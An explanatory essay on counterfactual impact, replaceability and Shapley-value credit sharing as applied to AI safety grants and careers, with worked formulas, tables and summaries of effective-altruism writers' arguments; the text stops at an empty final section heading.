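# Counterfactual Impact and Replaceability in AI Safety: Estimating What an Intervention Adds

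## What counterfactual impact means and how it changes the case for acting

The counterfactual impact of an action is the value of the world with the action minus the value of the world without it. Someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have taken adds less than the full value of the work, and so does a donor who funds something another donor was about to fund. The idea is routine in economics and charity evaluation. It matters for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because a safety grant, research result or law reduces the risk only by what it adds to what others would have done.

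Subtracting what would have happened anyway can change whether an action's impact is good or bad, as well as how large it is. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an eager bystander who pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The injured person survives, but with permanent spinal damage that the paramedics would have avoided. The bystander appears to have saved a life, but caused an injury compared with what would have happened otherwise.

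The baseline is what would have happened otherwise, including whatever other people would have done in response. Nobody can observe it, and contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good), note that considerable doubt about it can remain even after the action is over. Governments face the same difficulty when they appraise their own programmes. In research on public support for housing, the UK government (2023) uses the word "additionality" for the extent to which something happens at all, on a larger scale, or earlier because of an intervention. Its appraisers need to estimate additionality to convert gross effects into net ones, and AI safety funders need to estimate it for the same reason.

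### From gross to net efficacy

Suppose a foundation funds a team that tests new AI models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. The gross efficacy, g, is the share of the risk of catastrophe that the team's work removes, compared with a world in which nobody does this testing. If we set g at 0.1% for illustration, a 10% chance of catastrophe would fall to 9.99%.

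Now suppose a second foundation had its eye on the same team, and without the first grant would have paid for four-fifths of the work. (An 80% chance of its paying for everything comes to the same thing on average.) That fraction is the displacement share, d. The risk would have fallen by d × g anyway, so the first grant adds only

g − dg = g × (1 − d)

which is 0.02%.

It is tempting to stop there, but the second foundation still has its money. It will spend that money on something else, and the something else may also reduce the risk. Let v stand for how much good the freed money does, per unit, relative to the testing it would have paid for. The freed money then adds d × g × v, and the whole sum is

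net efficacy = g − dg + dgv = g × (1 − d(1 − v))

If the second foundation's next project is half as useful as the testing, v is 0.5 and the net efficacy is 0.06%, three times the figure calculated without the freed money.

*Doing good together*, by 80,000 Hours, describes the same sum in words. Suppose Amy takes an opportunity that Bob might have taken. Her impact is the value of the opportunity, minus the part that would have happened anyway, plus the value of whatever Bob does instead. 80,000 Hours reports that people in effective altruism often make the subtraction but forget the addition. It also expects v to be less than 1, because Bob's second choice is probably less effective than his first and his goals may differ somewhat from Amy's. If Bob's alternative would have little value, Amy can drop the last term.

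When displacement is total, d equals 1 and the formula reduces to g × v. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a research report for the donor-advice group Founders Pledge, gives an example. A charity can use $100, and a large benefactor will fill whatever gap remains. If a smaller donor gives $50, the charity still ends up with $100 and the benefactor has $50 left over. The smaller gift is therefore worth whatever the benefactor's next use of that $50 is worth.

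In *The fungibility question*, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates d and v for a global health programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. It puts the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would have paid for the programme instead at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It values the other uses of money from the Global Fund, one of those two funders, at about 14% of the malaria programme. If that 14% holds for both funders, the formula gives a counterfactual impact of about 83% of the gross effect in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell's staff concede that the probabilities are subjective guesses. The estimate of v is low because GiveWell thinks this programme is far better than what the big funders would buy next. In AI safety, v could be much higher, because a specialist funder whose grant is no longer needed will probably fund another safety project.

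v is not limited to the range between 0 and 1. It exceeds 1 when the freed money or people do more good elsewhere, for example when the runner-up for a tester's job turns out to be a gifted policy adviser. With d at 0.8 and v at 1.5, the net efficacy is 0.14%, which is higher than the gross figure, and more displacement would raise it further. It can therefore make sense to take a job that someone else would have done equally well.

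A negative v means that the freed resources do harm. For example, the engineers whom the testing team no longer needs might speed up the development of the systems it tests. If d is 0.8, the grant as a whole raises the risk once v drops below −0.25, however good the testing is. The bystander at the accident did harm for a different reason, which is that the bystander displaced better work, so d was in effect greater than 1.

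Spending can also attract money from other funders. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000, which brings in another $5,000 from a government, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives for its own $5,000, or about $6.66 a life. In the formula, d is negative here because the partner's contribution counts in the charity's favour, minus what the partner's money would otherwise have achieved.

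### The probability that justifies the cost

A funder deciding whether to pay for the testing team needs three more numbers: the probability of catastrophe P, the loss L if it happens, and the cost C. The grant pays when

P × L × net efficacy ≥ C

and so the lowest probability that justifies it is C / (L × net efficacy). Take an invented case in which the programme costs $100 million, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and g is 0.1% as before.

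| Displacement share (d) | Value of freed resources (v) | Net efficacy | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.06% | about 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.14% | about 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none is high enough |

Heavy displacement multiplies the required probability by five if the freed money is wasted, but by less than two if that money does half as much good elsewhere. An argument about whether someone else would have funded the work is therefore incomplete without an account of what that funder did with the money instead.

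Whether displacement changes the decision depends on how far P is from the required probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI misalignment (systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) by 2030 at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic efforts by companies and governments. If a catastrophe in their sense would cost $10 trillion, both figures exceed every required probability in the table except the last, so displacement doesn't change the decision in the other cases. If the testing were ten times less effective, the decision would depend on d and v, because the required probability would be 10% with no displacement, 50% with d at 0.8 and the freed money wasted, and about 17% with d at 0.8 and the freed money half as useful.

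The survey also gives a sense of scale for g. A fall from 17% to 9% means that all the pragmatic mitigation the experts had in mind would together remove a little under half of the misalignment risk. A single grant that removed 0.1% of the risk would contribute about 1/470 of that reduction.

Economists who ask how much to spend on AI risk use a similar product. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the risk and by the value of the lives at stake. With an effectiveness of 0.01 (1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level), a 1% risk, and remaining lives worth 180 times a year's consumption, the product is 1.8%, which suggests spending at least about that share of GDP. Jones would spend nothing only where the risk is low and mitigation hardly works. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics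 of p(doom)*, leave out the effectiveness term. They compare risky AI with a future in which a good outcome is certain in exchange for some consumption every year, and find that even on very low estimates of the danger, society should give up at least 10% of consumption. That figure assumes a remedy that always works, so the value of a real programme would have to be scaled down by its efficacy.

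These calculations are for society as a whole. Shulman and Thornley also take that perspective in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risk, without any appeal to the distant future. Displacement hardly arises at this level because there is no other funder. A single donor can't apply the conclusion so easily, since the world may spend far too little on AI safety even if a particular team had a second offer. Still, general underspending is some reason to expect a low d, because fewer projects have a second offer, and a high v, because good projects are going unfunded.

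### Three baselines that people confuse

"Without the action" can mean different things, and estimates of impact often switch between these meanings. In a hypothetical example, an engineer has an offer from the testing team, and the work is measured in made-up units.

The first baseline assumes that nobody would do the work if the engineer didn't. The engineer would do 10 units, so the impact looks like 10. Gross efficacy is measured against this baseline, and organisations usually use it when they describe their own achievements.

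On the second, the next most likely person does the work. The runner-up would do 7 units of good, so the engineer adds 3. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, and EA Forum contributors apply the idea to donations and fundraising as well as to jobs. But if the runner-up now does 4 units of good elsewhere, the engineer's total impact rises to 7. This is still a simplification, because the runner-up may take a post from a third person, who takes one from a fourth. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect", and a careful estimate of v has to include the whole chain.

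The third baseline is the engineer's own next-best option. Suppose that is a job drafting safety standards, which would add 5 units after accounting for displacement. Taking the testing post is then better by 7 − 5 = 2. Probably Good's *Counterfactual impact* (2023), another piece of career guidance, keeps this opportunity cost separate from replaceability, and the example shows why. An engineer who forgot the runner-up's new work would compare 3 with 5 and turn down the better job. One who stopped at the first baseline would compare 10 with 5 and take the better job, but would estimate the gain as 5 instead of 2.

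Flynn-Do builds the third baseline into estimates for charities that raise money for other charities. Staff at these fundraising charities could otherwise be earning and donating, or doing other useful work, and their salaries do not capture that loss. If seven in ten employees have pledged to give away part of their income and could do good worth twice their salaries elsewhere, Flynn-Do divides the charity's apparent effect by 1 + 0.7 × 2, which leaves 42% of it. In the rule for required probability, the cost C accounts for the alternative use of money by assuming that the $100 million would otherwise buy $100 million of ordinary value. A donor whose alternative is another safety project should compare the net effects of the two projects directly.

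### Channels of displacement and ways of counting

Displacement can occur in four areas of AI safety work. In funding, one funder's grant may lead another to give less to the same recipient, which charity evaluators call funging, or to give more, which they call leverage. In hiring, an employer who loses one candidate may hire the next. In research, a second group might have reached the same finding later, in which case the first group's work adds only the value of having the finding sooner. In policy, legislators or companies may have been about to adopt the same rule, or a similar one, regardless of who campaigned for it.

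People who accept the definition of counterfactual impact still disagree about how to apply it. One view is that people should subtract what their replacement would have achieved. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity doctor, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week in a post where her replacement would save nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. In the formula, d is 0.9 and v is zero. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher should claim credit only for what they add beyond what the runner-up for the job would have done.

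A second view is to discount much less. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) gives several reasons: the post may stay empty, the best candidate may be far better than the next, and the person who would have taken the job is free to do other good work. If Sophie's replacement went on to save five lives a week elsewhere, Sophie's own contribution would be six. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discuss the ratio of actual to apparent impact, which equals 1 − d(1 − v). Todd's rough guess is that replacement might halve a person's impact, which he regards as a small correction compared with the uncertainty about how much good the organisation does. The two views differ on the sizes of d and v, and evidence could in principle settle this, probably with different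 answers for different jobs.

The third view objects to using subtraction to measure contributions and shares credit instead. Suppose the testing team needed both a funder and a company willing to give it access to unreleased models. If either had been missing, there would have been no testing, so each can truthfully claim the whole result, and the claims add up to twice what happened. If instead there were two funders and each would have replaced the other, neither had any counterfactual impact on the testing, even though it took place. People who hold this view would divide the result among the contributors, for example by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined.

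## The replaceability argument and its authors' later doubts

Surgery became the standard illustration of replaceability because a surgeon's achievements seem easy to count. In *Replaceability* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman imagines a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 lives. If she retires at 47 instead, her colleagues work somewhat longer hours until the hospital finds a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 patients she would have saved.

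Defenders of discounting think many sought-after jobs attract enough capable applicants that the employer would fill the post even if one of them withdrew. 80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started, partly because other advice on ethical careers was mainly about the good a job does directly.

### MacAskill's case for earning and donating

MacAskill used replaceability to argue that many altruistic graduates should not work for charities. In his example, Sophie would add one life a week as a charity doctor, rather than ten, because someone else would otherwise do the job. She would earn $50,000 a year. In a more lucrative career she could earn $150,000, give away $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. Somebody would take her place in either job, but her replacement in the lucrative one would probably keep the money. Replacement therefore removes most of her impact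 as a doctor but hardly any of her impact as a donor.

MacAskill has three other arguments for donating. First, Sophie's $100,000 would pay for two charity workers. Second, she could donate to the best charity she knows of, but could only work for one that offers her a job. This matters because the best health programmes in poor countries do about 60 times as much good with the same resources as the median programme. Third, she could switch causes as the evidence changed, which is harder for someone with a specialised career.

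He then roughly estimates how much more good the donor does. A typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, while half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. The donor therefore does 2 × 10 / 0.5 = 40 times as much good. The choice of charity accounts for a factor of ten and replacement for only a factor of two, which matches Todd's rough guess seven years later that replacement might halve a person's impact. If the graduate already has an offer from one of the best organisations, the factor of ten disappears and the ratio falls to four. It falls further if the organisation can't hire an equally good worker with the donated salary.

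MacAskill came to think that donors were less scarce than he had supposed. According to *If you want to do the most good*, a blog article from Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, by 2015 he was recommending this path, known as earning to give, to only a small proportion of people. One of his reasons was that effective altruist organisations reported a greater shortage of talent than of money.

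### Following the chain of replacements

In his 2012 thesis, a year before MacAskill's paper came out, Todd had already questioned the comparison with a single replacement, which he calls the "Simple Analysis". Each replacement leaves a post for the next person (the Iteration Effect), so he prefers a "Sophisticated Analysis" that adds up every step of the chain. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in Sophie's case, but sets the complications aside as empirical matters that don't affect the philosophical point.

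The complications can change the answer a great deal. Suppose Ruth has an offer for post A at an AI safety organisation. If she declines, Omar will take post A instead of post B at another organisation, Lena will take post B instead of post C, and post C will stay empty.

| Post | If Ruth accepts | If Ruth declines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ruth does 100 | Omar does 90 | 10 |
| B | Omar does 60 | Lena does 50 | 10 |
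| C | Lena does 30 | empty | 30 |
| Total | 190 | 140 | 50 |

The naive estimate of Ruth's impact is 100, the amount she does in the job. The Simple Analysis gives 10, her margin over Omar, and counting the whole chain gives 50. In the formula for net efficacy, d is 0.9 and v is about 0.44 (40/90), because Ruth displaced 90 units and the two people who move add 40 between them.

Ruth still has to subtract the value of her next-best use of her time. If that would add 35 units after accounting for its own chain of replacements, post A is better by 15, but the Simple Analysis would lead her to turn it down.

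Another mistake is to stop one step later and credit Ruth with everything Omar does in post B. That gives 10 + 60 = 70, which is too high because Lena would have done 50 of those 60 units. More than half of Ruth's true impact comes from post C, at an organisation she may never have heard of, so a correct estimate depends on facts that are hard for her to learn.

*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an EA Forum post, describes a similar chain. A software developer takes a job at one charity, which frees the runner-up to work for a second, and the person the second would otherwise have hired moves on to a third. The author limits the argument to fields where applicants have similar aims, such as charities and uncontroversial parts of the civil service. If Omar, after losing post A, went back to writing commercial software that did nothing for safety, the chain would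 stop there and Ruth would have added 10.

### Where the chain ends

Ruth's impact is as high as 50 because accepting the job gives the field an extra worker, so three people work in the three posts instead of two. Suppose instead that, if Ruth declined, the third organisation would hire Sam from outside the field, who would do 25 units in post C. Ruth's arrival then keeps Sam out, so the difference at C is only 5 and her total impact is 25, plus any good that Sam does elsewhere.

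If the candidates were also equally good at each job, all the differences would be zero, and Ruth would add only what Sam did outside the field. The chain's total effect is zero only when three conditions all hold: the number of filled posts stays the same, the candidates are interchangeable, and the last person displaced has nothing useful to do. A crowded profession with a fixed number of places may come close to meeting these conditions.

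When the number of posts is fixed but the candidates differ, you can estimate what a person adds by comparing them with the candidate their presence leaves without a post. Suppose a field has three equally important posts and four people, who would do 100, 90, 80 and 70 units of good in any of them. The top three do 270 units in total, and without the best person the other three do 240. The best person therefore adds 30 units, which is the gap between them and the fourth person, while the gap between them and the second person is only 10.

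An EA Forum contributor builds on this idea, borrowing from baseball statistics, and compares four ways of thinking about impact. The naive view counts everything a person does in the job. The single-comparison view is Todd's Simple Analysis. The replacement view subtracts what someone barely good enough to enter the field would have done. The "God view" is the full counterfactual impact, including every knock-on effect on other people's work, but nobody knows enough to calculate it.

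The contributor tested the other three views against the God view by simulating thousands of choices between two fields. In one test, the fields differed only in size, with 1,000 people competing for 100 jobs in one and 100 people competing for 10 in the other. The large field came out ahead 49% of the time under the God view and 53% under the replacement view, but only 26% under the single-comparison view. Talent is more thinly spread in a small field, so the next candidate down tends to be noticeably worse, and the single-comparison view counts that gap as the whole loss.

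In a field as small as AI safety, a wide gap between the first and second candidates may make a job look more valuable than it is. But the contributor gives only a 15% chance that people would have noticeably more impact if they used the replacement view. It is often unclear who counts as part of the field, and the simulations fix the number of jobs in advance, so they leave out posts that stay empty, like C.

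### How many jobs one more worker adds

Whether the number of jobs is fixed is partly a question for economics. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* answers it with the textbook model of supply and demand. When one more person is willing to do a job, wages fall very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other workers respond by leaving for different industries. The number of jobs that the newcomer adds, on average, is

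e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d is the elasticity of demand (how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages) and e_s is the elasticity of supply (how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds). If the two are equal, one more worker adds half a job and displaces half a worker, so d is 0.5. If employers respond twice as strongly as workers, the newcomer adds two-thirds of a job.

80,000 Hours argues that even one extra worker affects a labour market on average. If 1,000 extra workers would change hiring, one extra worker has an average of a thousandth of that effect, even though most individual arrivals change nothing.

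The article tentatively estimates how many jobs one more entrant adds in several kinds of work. The figure is close to zero where a profession limits its numbers, as with barristers in the UK. It is probably below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because workers there can easily move to other industries. It may lie between 0.5 and 1 in charities, because people who want charity work tend to stay when pay falls. These are informed guesses, since economists have few estimates of elasticities for particular industries, and they don't measure how well people do the jobs.

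At some employers the figure may be close to 1. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn describes firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, that hire every qualified person they can find, so a new hire takes nobody's place. In the comments, Paul Christiano, later a leading AI safety researcher, doubts that this lasts. The firm has to set a hiring threshold somewhere, and will probably raise it as its sector gets more crowded. If he is right, some displacement still happens, but later and spread across the sector, where the person who caused it can't see it.

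Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, traces displacement through the whole economy. If each displaced worker displaces another, the newcomer's eventual effect is to enlarge the labour force. In a market that already uses workers fairly efficiently, it would then hardly matter which job the newcomer took, because any job would add a little more of whatever the economy rewards at the margin. Christiano avoids this conclusion by noting that people choose jobs for their values as well as for pay. Someone who takes a job partly because it does good slightly changes which jobs the labour force as a whole is willing to do, and so which jobs employers can fill.

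Christiano presents this as a series of analyses, each less naive than the last, and says he doesn't know whether the later ones are sound. He makes an exception for people whose values are so unusual that they take jobs nobody else would consider. The exception matters for AI safety because when few others would take a job, most of its direct impact depends on the person who does. For a popular job, much of the benefit may come from adding one more willing worker to the field.

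### What Todd took back

By 2015 Todd thought that people were relying on replaceability far too much. His article for 80,000 Hours gave three reasons. A post may stay empty if the first choice turns it down, and the first choice may be much better than the runner-up, so d is often well below 1. If the first choice takes the post, the runner-up is free to do useful work elsewhere, so v is above zero. In Ruth's case the third reason alone raises the answer from 10 to 50.

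Todd had seen some people misuse the argument to dismiss the harm done by a job they wanted for other reasons, such as the salary, and others misuse it to dismiss the good they could do at an effective charity. Both groups went from claiming that their true impact was smaller than it looked to claiming that it was negligible, but Todd pointed out that half of a large benefit or harm is still large.

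Todd accepted some of the blame. In its early days, 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and it was slow to correct this after noticing the misuse. He worried that some people had become too reluctant to join high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself, and he apologised. He also wondered whether it would have been better not to draw attention to replaceability, since people who ignored it sometimes had more accurate views than people who applied it only partly.

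The retraction was only partial. Todd still held that true impact differs from apparent impact, and he kept a weaker version of the argument for donating. Few people give away 30% of their income, so money from someone who does is very unlikely to have gone to charity otherwise. He advised job-seekers to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or else to rely on things that are easier to judge, such as how well they fit the job and how much good the organisation does.

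In the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd added that the corrections tend to offset each other. If an equally good candidate is waiting, taking the job frees that person to do something else, and if nobody is waiting, the person who takes the job keeps the full credit. Koehler raised the case of a field with only a hundred useful openings, where someone takes the last one and the runner-up has nowhere useful to go. Todd agreed that replaceability matters more in that case, but noted that the runner-up could still earn money and donate some of it.

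Koehler's case is the strongest for heavy discounting because both d and v are likely to favour it there. The Simple Analysis may be nearly right when organisations can't grow and good candidates outnumber posts, but it can be badly wrong when posts go unfilled for lack of qualified people. Some jobs lie in between. The EA Forum writer who posted about coworkers, for example, thinks that part of their impact came from taking an important job that might otherwise have stood empty for a couple of months.

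### "Someone else would do the harm"

Replaceability is most controversial when used to defend work that hurts people, a defense that can appeal to safety-minded people considering jobs at companies building advanced AI. MacAskill argues for what he calls the Strong Claim, that it is often ethically better to earn and donate through a "morally controversial" job than through a less well-paid innocuous one. He means jobs in petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance, and excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing and child trafficking.

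MacAskill rejects the objection that doing harm in order to donate resembles killing one person and using the organs to save five. The organ donor would otherwise have lived, he argues, whereas the harm from a sought-after job will happen whoever takes it. If Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer, she probably causes no more carbon emissions than her replacement would have, so nobody is worse off and the people who receive her donations are better off. He compares her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway. Even Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought that Jim should probably do it.

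Taking a harmful job can change who is harmed, since a trader who speculates on wheat, for example, will make different trades from whoever would otherwise have had the job. MacAskill defends the trader on the grounds that she does not intend the harm. If she does less harm than her replacement would have done, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train towards a smaller group of people. If she does as much or more, her donations must do far more good than the harm. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

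The second objection concerns integrity. In another of Williams's examples, George is offered work at a chemical weapons factory and knows that a keener candidate will take the job if he refuses. MacAskill grants that George's deep opposition to these weapons gives him a strong reason to refuse, but replies that many young people have no such deep opposition to the lucrative careers open to them. He thinks that others' opposition rests on a mistake, and that someone who avoids oil companies only because they damage the climate should reconsider if working for one would help to protect it. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx.

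MacAskill also considers practical worries, including burnout and the risk that wealthy colleagues will weaken a donor's ideals. He suggests publicly pledging to donate and trying the job for a year or two.

The petrochemical case depends on the Simple Analysis. MacAskill compares Sophie with one replacement and assumes that the industry does the same amount of work either way. If one more willing engineer adds half a job, the industry does more work because of her. The engineer she displaces may also move to another oil company, and the chain of displacement then runs through harmful jobs. If the numbers in Ruth's table measured harm, she would be responsible for only 10 units under the Simple Analysis, when she had added 50. If Sophie's choice adds harm in this way, some people are worse off because of it, and her case no longer resembles Jim's. She would need the wheat trader's defence,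 which requires the benefits to be much larger than the harm.

Employers try to hire the candidate who will do the job best, and if the job is harmful, that person may also do the most damage. Schindler avoided this by running his factories badly, but an ordinary employee who did her job badly would risk losing the salary that was supposed to justify taking it.

Some harms happen only because a particular person takes the job. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, concludes that seriously harmful careers are a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even for people who care only about consequences and expect that someone else would otherwise take the job. An altruist in such a career can damage their movement's reputation and may gradually lose their moral habits. An ordinary replacement would not have harmed the movement, so d is close to zero for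 these harms.

People who stand to gain from a harmful job also have a motive to believe they are replaceable. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments on whether people justify selfish choices by saying that someone else would make them anyway. According to the 2017 working paper of the same title, participants did not use this excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could step in. The excuse may therefore be most tempting in new kinds of work, where people have not yet agreed on what is acceptable.

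For people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, even perfect replaceability would not justify such an act. Todd's 2015 article gives the example of shooting someone a moment before a hitman would have killed them, which would still be wrong. In the Uehiro Centre's article, the author makes the same point against MacAskill, asking why replaceability would excuse a banker but not a drug dealer who gives generously to the village. MacAskill's worries about reputation don't distinguish the two cases, since bankers were unpopular after the 2008 financial crisis and some communities in Mexico and Colombia admire drug dealers.

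The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in the comments that a hitman violates people's rights, while a banker who keeps within the law contributes to harm at most indirectly. On his view, replaceability counts only in cases like the banker's. The Uehiro Centre article's author accepts that this distinction may work in most cases, but imagines ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone. Each contributes only part of the harm, yet each still seems to act reprehensibly. Chappell's distinction is close to the line MacAskill draws between controversial and reprehensible careers. By drawing it, Chappell also concedes the critic's main point, because the limit comes from a principle about rights, not from replaceability itself.

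In their later article, 80,000 Hours defend some jobs in finance without relying on replaceability. They imagine someone who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a charity that distributes malaria nets. Using 2016 figures, they estimate that the gift does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. They put the average harm of a finance job at no more than about $70,000 a year. On these estimates, the benefit is more than 50 times the harm, even without fully allowing for the chance that someone else would have caused that harm.

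Even that ratio does not justify every job. The authors' rough impression is that many ethicists would permit a serious wrong only if the benefits were about 100 times as large as the harm, though benefits two to five times as large may be enough when the harm is an unintended side effect. They therefore rule out selling mortgages by deception, however much the seller donates. They see little wrong with winning money from wealthy investors who understand the risks.

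## Sharing credit among many actors: Shapley values and the objections to them

Counterfactual impact works well for one person at a time, but when several people contribute to the same project, their separate impacts often don't add up to what the project achieved. In the earlier example of the testing team, the sum was too high when the work needed both a funder and a company, and too low when either of two funders would have paid.

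*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an EA Forum post, describes a project worth x that needs four organisations. Each organisation has a counterfactual impact of x, even though their combined impact is also only x. In *The Shapley Value*, a set of slides for a game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that if everybody is essential to a project, it doesn't produce enough to pay each person what they add.

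Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time, so their counterfactual impacts on its invention add up to zero, apart from any difference in timing. The same goes for two safety teams that find the same flaw in an AI model in the same week.

Organisations that recruit people or raise money for a cause can easily count the same result several times. Suppose an AI safety course, a career adviser and a grant-maker each spend $40,000 to bring the same researcher into the field. The researcher would not have come if any one of them had been missing, and the research is worth $100,000. Each organisation can truthfully report $2.50 of research for every dollar it spent, but together they spent $120,000 to get research worth $100,000.

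All three reports are correct. To find the course's impact, we imagine a world without the course in which the adviser and the grant-maker carry on. To find the combined impact of all three, we imagine a world without any of them. These are different comparisons, so the individual impacts need not add up to the combined impact.

It is a mistake to add up the actors' counterfactual impacts. A donor who knows that the adviser and the grant-maker will spend their money regardless should pay for the course, because $40,000 then produces research worth $100,000. A foundation that would have to pay for all three should spend its money elsewhere, because the same research would cost it $120,000.

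### How the Shapley value divides a result

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result so that the shares always add up to the total. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as what that player can expect to add to "a coalition formed at random". If the contributors arrive one by one, each is credited with the increase in value when they arrive. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that increase over every possible order of arrival.

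To write this as a formula, let n be the number of contributors and v(S) the value that a group S would produce by itself. Contributor i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is what i adds to S. With only one contributor, the formula reduces to counterfactual impact.

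Two hypothetical donors, Ines and Karl, together fund a testing programme worth 100 units. Ines could have paid for a smaller programme worth 40 alone, while Karl's money alone would have been too little to start anything. If Ines arrives first, she adds 40 and Karl adds 60. If Karl arrives first, he adds nothing and Ines adds 100. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 70 for Ines and 30 for Karl. Their counterfactual impacts are 100 and 60, which add up to 160. With two contributors, each one's Shapley value equals what they could have achieved alone plus half of the gain from working together.

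| Situation | Ines alone | Karl alone | Both | Counterfactual impact (Ines, Karl) | Shapley value (Ines, Karl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal donors | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100, 60 | 70, 30 |
| The programme needs both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |
| Either donor is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

The Shapley values in the last two rows are the same, although Karl's withdrawal would end the programme in one case and make no difference in the other. The averaging that makes the shares add up also hides this difference, which is a problem when people use the shares to decide what to do.

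Shapley justified the rule by showing that it is the only one that satisfies three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* calls efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the people who make a difference share the whole value. Symmetry means that people who contribute in the same way get the same share. Linearity means that a person's share of two projects combined equals the sum of their shares of each.

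Many accounts add a fourth condition, that someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Shapley's version of efficiency already includes this condition. Without it, splitting every total equally among everybody, including bystanders, would also satisfy the other axioms. But the axioms are about how to divide a total, and they don't show that people should choose whatever gives them the largest share.

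### Sempere's case for the Shapley value

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that effective altruists should optimise for Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. One of his reasons is that counterfactual impact can reward people for acting last. A donor who waits until her partner has paid and then completes the sum can treat the partner's gift as given and claim the whole result. Shapley value removes this advantage by averaging each donor's contribution over every order in which they could have given.

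He also applies the rule to funging. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets. Without it, the UK's Department for International Development (DFID) would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The total benefit is worth $1.25 million of nets. AMF's counterfactual impact is

$1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000

which matches the formula for net efficacy with d and v both at 0.5. DFID's counterfactual impact is $250,000, so the two figures fall $250,000 short of the total. To find the Shapley values, note that AMF adds $1 million if it arrives first and $750,000 if it arrives second, an average of $875,000. DFID gets the other $375,000.

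With leverage, the counterfactual figures are too high instead. Suppose AMF's $1 million prompts the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent half as well. AMF's counterfactual impact is $1.2 million and the Gates Foundation's is $400,000, which together exceed the actual total of $1.4 million. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the total.

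Sempere also considers an organisation with one vacancy, worth 100 units once somebody fills it, and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, because another would take the job. He gives the organisation a Shapley value of 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but those are the figures for six applicants. If the organisation and n applicants arrive in random order, the organisation adds 100 units unless it arrives first, so its share is n/(n + 1). An applicant adds 100 only if the organisation arrives first and the applicant second, which happens with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). With seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.79.

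The correction doesn't affect his conclusion that most of the credit goes to whoever created the post. But an applicant shouldn't use shares of credit to choose a job. Suppose one of the seven could do a project worth 1 unit instead. The post looks better because the applicant's share is 1.79, but if that applicant does the project, someone else fills the post and the total is 101 instead of 100.

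### When many people try to solve the same problem

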